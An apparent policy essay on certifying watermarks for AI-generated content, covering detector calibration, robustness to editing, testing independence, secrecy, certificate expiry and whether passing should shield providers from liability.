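| Quality | Effects of the mark on readers' preferences, task scores, variety and speed |
| Robustness | Types and amounts of editing, the attacker's knowledge, and the detector's error rates after each |
| Calibration | Number of texts used to set the detector, chosen error limits, and a validity date |
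| Interoperability | How outsiders can use the detector, with what query limits, and what happens when the provider retires it |
| Security | Who holds the keys, plus tests of forgery and removal |
| Monitoring | Warning signs, review dates, corrections and past versions |

The certificate must include unfavourable findings and identify the kinds of text for which the detector has not proved itself.

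A detector under this scheme gives one of three results: the text supports the presence of the provider's watermark, it does not support it, or the test is inconclusive. To set the detector, the provider collects marked and unmarked texts whose origin it knows from its own records. When a new text arrives, the detector calculates how unusual its score would be for an unmarked text:

*p*₀ = (1 + number of unmarked texts that scored at least as high) / (1 + number of unmarked texts).

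If 4 of 999 unmarked texts scored at least as high, *p*₀ is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The detector calculates *p*₁ in the same way from the marked texts that scored as low or lower. It rules out "unmarked" if *p*₀ is no higher than a limit α₀, and "marked" if *p*₁ is no higher than a limit α₁. The result is definite if the detector rules out exactly one label, and inconclusive if it rules out both or neither. Statisticians call this method *conformal prediction*.

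The two limits let a regulator treat the two errors differently. Delbianco and colleagues used 1% for wrongly attributing a text to the provider and 10% for wrongly excluding a marked one, because they consider a false attribution more serious. A 1% limit requires at least 99 unmarked texts, because *p*₀ cannot fall to 1% with fewer.

The guarantee means that the detector will report a mark in at most about 1% of unmarked texts, on average, provided they resemble the texts used to calibrate it. This doesn't make a reported mark 99% likely to be real. If a university checks 1,000 essays, 20 of them marked, the detector might flag 16 of the marked essays and about 10 of the other 980, so only about 62% of its positive results would be correct. Even a correct result doesn't establish who submitted or edited the text, and the absence of a mark doesn't show that a person wrote it.

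### How editing changes the result

The robustness field depends on how quickly editing weakens the mark. If an editor replaces each token with probability δ, the average signal is proportional to (1 − δ)^(*h*+1), where *h* is the number of earlier tokens that affect the evidence from each one. With *h* at 4, replacing 20% of the tokens leaves about 33% of the positions intact, and replacing 36% leaves about 11%. The detector can't distinguish intact positions from damaged ones, so it has to average over all of them, and the damaged ones add noise. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the square of the intact share. In a text of about 4,000 tokens, 11% of the positions would be enough if the detector could use the intact ones alone. Because it has to average over all of them, it needs about 33% intact, since 0.33 squared is about 0.11.

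In the paper's simulation, the detector had to find 95% of marked texts with a false-positive rate of 1%. A certificate based on the naive reasoning would have stated that the watermark tolerates replacement of 36% of the tokens, but the true limit was 20%. An outside tester could expose an error of that size by editing some marked texts and running the detector on them.

The simulation also tested texts near the code's 200-token threshold. After an editor replaced 10% of the tokens, the detector confirmed the watermark in only 24% of marked texts and was inconclusive for about two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it confirmed the watermark in 90%. A provider can therefore meet its duty to mark a 200-token product review and still be unable to prove, after light editing, that its system wrote the review.

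A certificate can be badly wrong if it doesn't state how much editing it covers. Delbianco and colleagues calibrated the detector on clean text, then tested it on texts with 15% of the tokens replaced. It reported "not supported" for between 80% and 99.8% of the marked texts, instead of the promised 10%. A detector calibrated on similarly edited text would have called many of these texts inconclusive.

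The predictability of the text matters as much. With the same length and editing, 5% of the results were inconclusive for one group of texts and 52% for a more predictable group, which left less room for a watermark. A provider that published only its limits on length and editing would have hidden this difference.

These figures come from artificial text with a simplified, single-layer watermark, and the editor only swapped tokens at random, so they don't predict how a commercial watermark would perform after someone paraphrases or translates the text. They are more useful for deciding which conditions a certificate has to state than which numbers to put in it.

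### A request in four parts

Li and colleagues start from the provider's requirements. In *Made to Measure*, a request to their software TAILOR has the form

*u* = (*A*, α, *q*, *t*),

where the four parts are the attacks to survive, the false-positive limit, the minimum image quality and the time limit. If TAILOR reports that it can't meet a request, its answer could be useful evidence about technical feasibility, although it would cover only the three watermarks the software can combine.

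The quality limit *q* applies to the picture after the provider adds the mark. The settings of the listed attacks, not *q*, limit how much an attacker can damage the picture. The request doesn't include the share of attacked images in which the detector must still find the mark. Li and colleagues set that share separately, so a certificate that copied only the four parts would omit the most important number.

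The false-positive limit covers one check of one image against one identity. If a provider gave every user a separate mark and checked an image against 1,000 of them, a limit of 0.01% per check would allow a nearly 10% chance that an unmarked image matched at least one user. A certificate therefore has to state how many checks its error rate covers.

| What a reader needs to know | EU code | Delbianco and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
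|---|---|---|---|
| Edits and attacks | Named types, without settings | Named types and amounts | A list with settings |
| Attacker's knowledge | Not stated | Stated | No secret key and no unmarked original |
| Attacker's time, skill and number of attempts | Not stated | No field | Not stated |
| False positives | Measured, with no limit | A limit the provider chooses | A limit in the request |
| Missed marks | Measured, with no limit | A limit the provider chooses | A separate setting |
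| Damage the attacker may do | Not stated | Changes in wording and meaning | Implied by the attack settings |
| End of validity | Regular retesting, with no date | A date and a list of versions | Not stated |

The attacker effort row is empty for all three. A certificate could fill it with a rating of attack potential, as Common Criteria does. A certificate for an AI safeguard would also need to state how many attempts the tester assumed, because a safeguard with a low failure rate per attempt can be almost certain to fail at least once in a hundred attempts.

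### Who sets the thresholds

Providers have a reasonable case for setting their own thresholds. They know their systems, and no single number could suit both a 200-token message and a two-hour film. A figure in a regulation might also be out of date within a year. For now, the EU's code lets providers set their own thresholds.

A certificate can mislead if the provider chooses the threshold after running its tests. The text certificate's guarantee fails, according to its paper, if someone picks the most favourable group of calibration texts after seeing a score. A provider could likewise choose a whole certificate's terms after seeing its results. Even an honest provider's results for the same watermark can vary widely with the false-positive rate it permits, as HiDDeN's scores in the WARP benchmark showed.

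Under the code's long-term plan, the AI Office would endorse common benchmarks after consulting the AI Board and a task force that is to include signatories. Companies would therefore help write the tests they have to pass. Excluding them would probably produce worse tests because they have much of the expertise, but they also have an interest in easy tests.

Engineers, including those who work for providers, are well placed to decide which edits to test, at what settings, and at which false-positive rate everyone should report. But a public authority should decide how many failures to accept, because that requires weighing the harm to writers wrongly accused of using AI after a false positive against the harm to people deceived by a fake after a missed mark, and no measurement can settle that. The privacy researchers likewise left their privacy parameter to policymakers. Until an authority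 decides, it could at least require providers to record their thresholds before testing. Delbianco and colleagues already have the provider choose its acceptance criteria before deployment.

### Who tests, and with what access

Internal testing is quick and relatively cheap, and the provider already has the keys, the logs and the unreleased versions. It is probably enough for routine checks such as compression and cropping, as long as outsiders can repeat them. The EU's code makes that possible by giving independent researchers free, unlimited use of detectors. The same access would be very useful to an attacker posing as a researcher, so the provider has to verify who is asking.

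Adversarial testing is harder to leave to the company. Its staff may lack the time or incentive to break a product that is about to launch, and a weak attack makes the product look more secure than it is. An outside tester helps only if they actually test the product.

Assessments under the FTC's older orders show how this can go wrong. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray argued that these assessments fell well short of audits, partly because assessors could rely on statements from the company's own managers. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook and found its privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook had chosen and paid PwC itself, as was usual. The FTC's newer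 orders address part of this criticism by requiring assessors to identify their evidence and giving the agency a say in who is chosen, but companies still pay their assessors.

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Under a law signed in July 2026, large developers of the most advanced models will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can establish whether a developer has kept its promises, but the auditor would learn little about how hard the safeguards are to defeat without attacking them or examining records of other people's attacks.

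Two companies have let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It can't block their reports, but it may insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These groups also publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope with each of them in advance, and it may remove confidential information or ask them to delay publication.

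An evaluator inside the company can learn about failed internal tests, which an outside evaluator with only a login would probably never see. But evaluators who work beside a team for months may come to share its assumptions, and they may depend on the company to renew their access. Bank examiners have legal authority to inspect, whereas both AI companies granted access by agreement. Even so, six people with that much access could find more than a large audit firm that relies on management's answers.

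A certificate should state who tested the safeguard, who paid them, what they could see and what the company could remove from their report. A tester who had only the public detector can't support a claim about attackers who know the design. Testers should normally have the design documents for an adversarial test, because designs leak and employees change jobs. They would need the secret key only to run or check the detector, and could do that on the provider's premises.

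### What stays secret

Delbianco and colleagues would publish summary results but withhold the keys and any record detailed enough to guide an attack. A qualified assessor could see more in confidence. Withholding these details matters because a published attack method may help thousands of people remove a mark that the provider can't replace in pictures already in circulation.

Secrecy also protects bad products. If a provider publishes only a detection rate, outsiders can't tell whether the tester tried a serious attack. A provider might also describe an embarrassing result as too dangerous to release. A certificate that relied on a secret design would become worthless if the design leaked.

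A certificate can address both concerns by giving the attacker's knowledge, hours, equipment, number of attempts and success rate without explaining how the attack worked. It can also include a hash of the test data, as the proposed text certificate does. The hash reveals nothing useful about the data, but in a dispute an assessor can use it to check that the provider has not swapped in an easier set.

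The EU's code lets a provider restrict access to its detector for plain text while the detector remains unreliable. Delbianco and colleagues point out that this gives the provider less reason to improve it, because a better detector would face more public scrutiny. Bontcheva and colleagues made the restriction temporary, but it lasts until better detectors become the state of the art, and providers influence when that happens.

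### What ends a certificate

A change to the product is the easiest case. Under the text proposal, any material change to the model, the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), the detector or its calibration creates a new version that needs its own results. A provider that updates its model every few weeks may find this expensive and would want to decide for itself which changes are material. It should have to justify those decisions, because a small change can matter. For example, a new version that writes more predictable text would be harder to watermark, even if the watermarking code stayed the same.

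It is harder to decide whether a new attack should cancel a certificate. If every published attack did, a single paper could put a dozen companies in breach overnight, perhaps because of an experiment nobody else could repeat. If none did, a provider could keep citing a 2026 test after a free removal tool had become popular. The EU's code takes a middle position by requiring providers to follow up any "substantiated" shortcoming that they find or that others report, but it sets no deadline.

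The dispute is partly about what the certificate claims. If four experts failed to remove the mark in 200 hours in May, that will always be true, but it may not mean that the mark is still hard to remove in December. Once someone has reproduced an attack within the certificate's conditions, the issuer could keep the historical results and withdraw only the claim about the present until a new test is done. An attack outside those conditions wouldn't contradict the certificate, though it might show that the conditions were too narrow.

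A picture may circulate for decades, and people will still need to interpret its watermark after the provider adopts a new one. The code requires any replacement detector to recognise earlier marks, and a provider that goes out of business must hand its detector to the authorities. A certificate for a new watermark should therefore leave the record of the old one in place.

### Whether passing should protect the provider

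A certificate would be worth more to providers if it protected them from liability. Ohio has offered such protection for data security since 2018. A business that follows a written security programme based on a recognised framework, such as those of NIST or the ISO 27000 standards, has a defence against tort claims that inadequate security caused a breach. The business has to prove that it qualified for the defence. When a framework is revised, the business has a year to comply with the new version. The defence doesn't stop regulators from acting under other laws.

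European standards bodies write EU *harmonised standards* at the Commission's request. A product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. The code of practice creates no such presumption, as Delbianco and colleagues point out. A future watermark standard would not automatically create one either, because as enacted in 2024, the AI Act's provision on presumptions (Article 40) covers high-risk systems and general-purpose models but not the duty to mark content. In its guidelines, the Commission nevertheless expects harmonised standards for detection to emerge.

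Supporters of safe harbours argue that companies invest more readily when they know what will satisfy a court. This argument has some force for watermarks, because the statutes are so vague that careful and careless providers face much the same uncertainty. A specific certificate would also help with the problem in LabMD, where the court refused to enforce an order that demanded only reasonable security.

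Critics can reply that a safe harbour rewards paperwork. Ohio's defence depends on having the right programme, regardless of the result, and a business may deserve that protection because thieves can defeat good security. But a watermark provider chooses the mark, and California's law requires one that is extraordinarily difficult to remove, so a conscientious attempt is not enough. Ohio's one-year grace period would also be far too long for an attack that spreads online in a day. And because there is no agreed benchmark, a safe harbour today would let companies gain immunity by passing tests they designed themselves.

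The critics have the better argument for now. Until an authority sets a passing threshold, a certificate should count as evidence that a provider can use in its defence and an opponent can challenge, which is roughly the position of the EU's code. Once there is a threshold and testing is independent, a presumption of compliance would be fair, but only for the version, edits and attackers listed in the certificate. It should not cover a weakness that the provider knew about and left out. Otherwise, a company whose own staff had removed the mark in an afternoon could rely on an outside test that missed the method.
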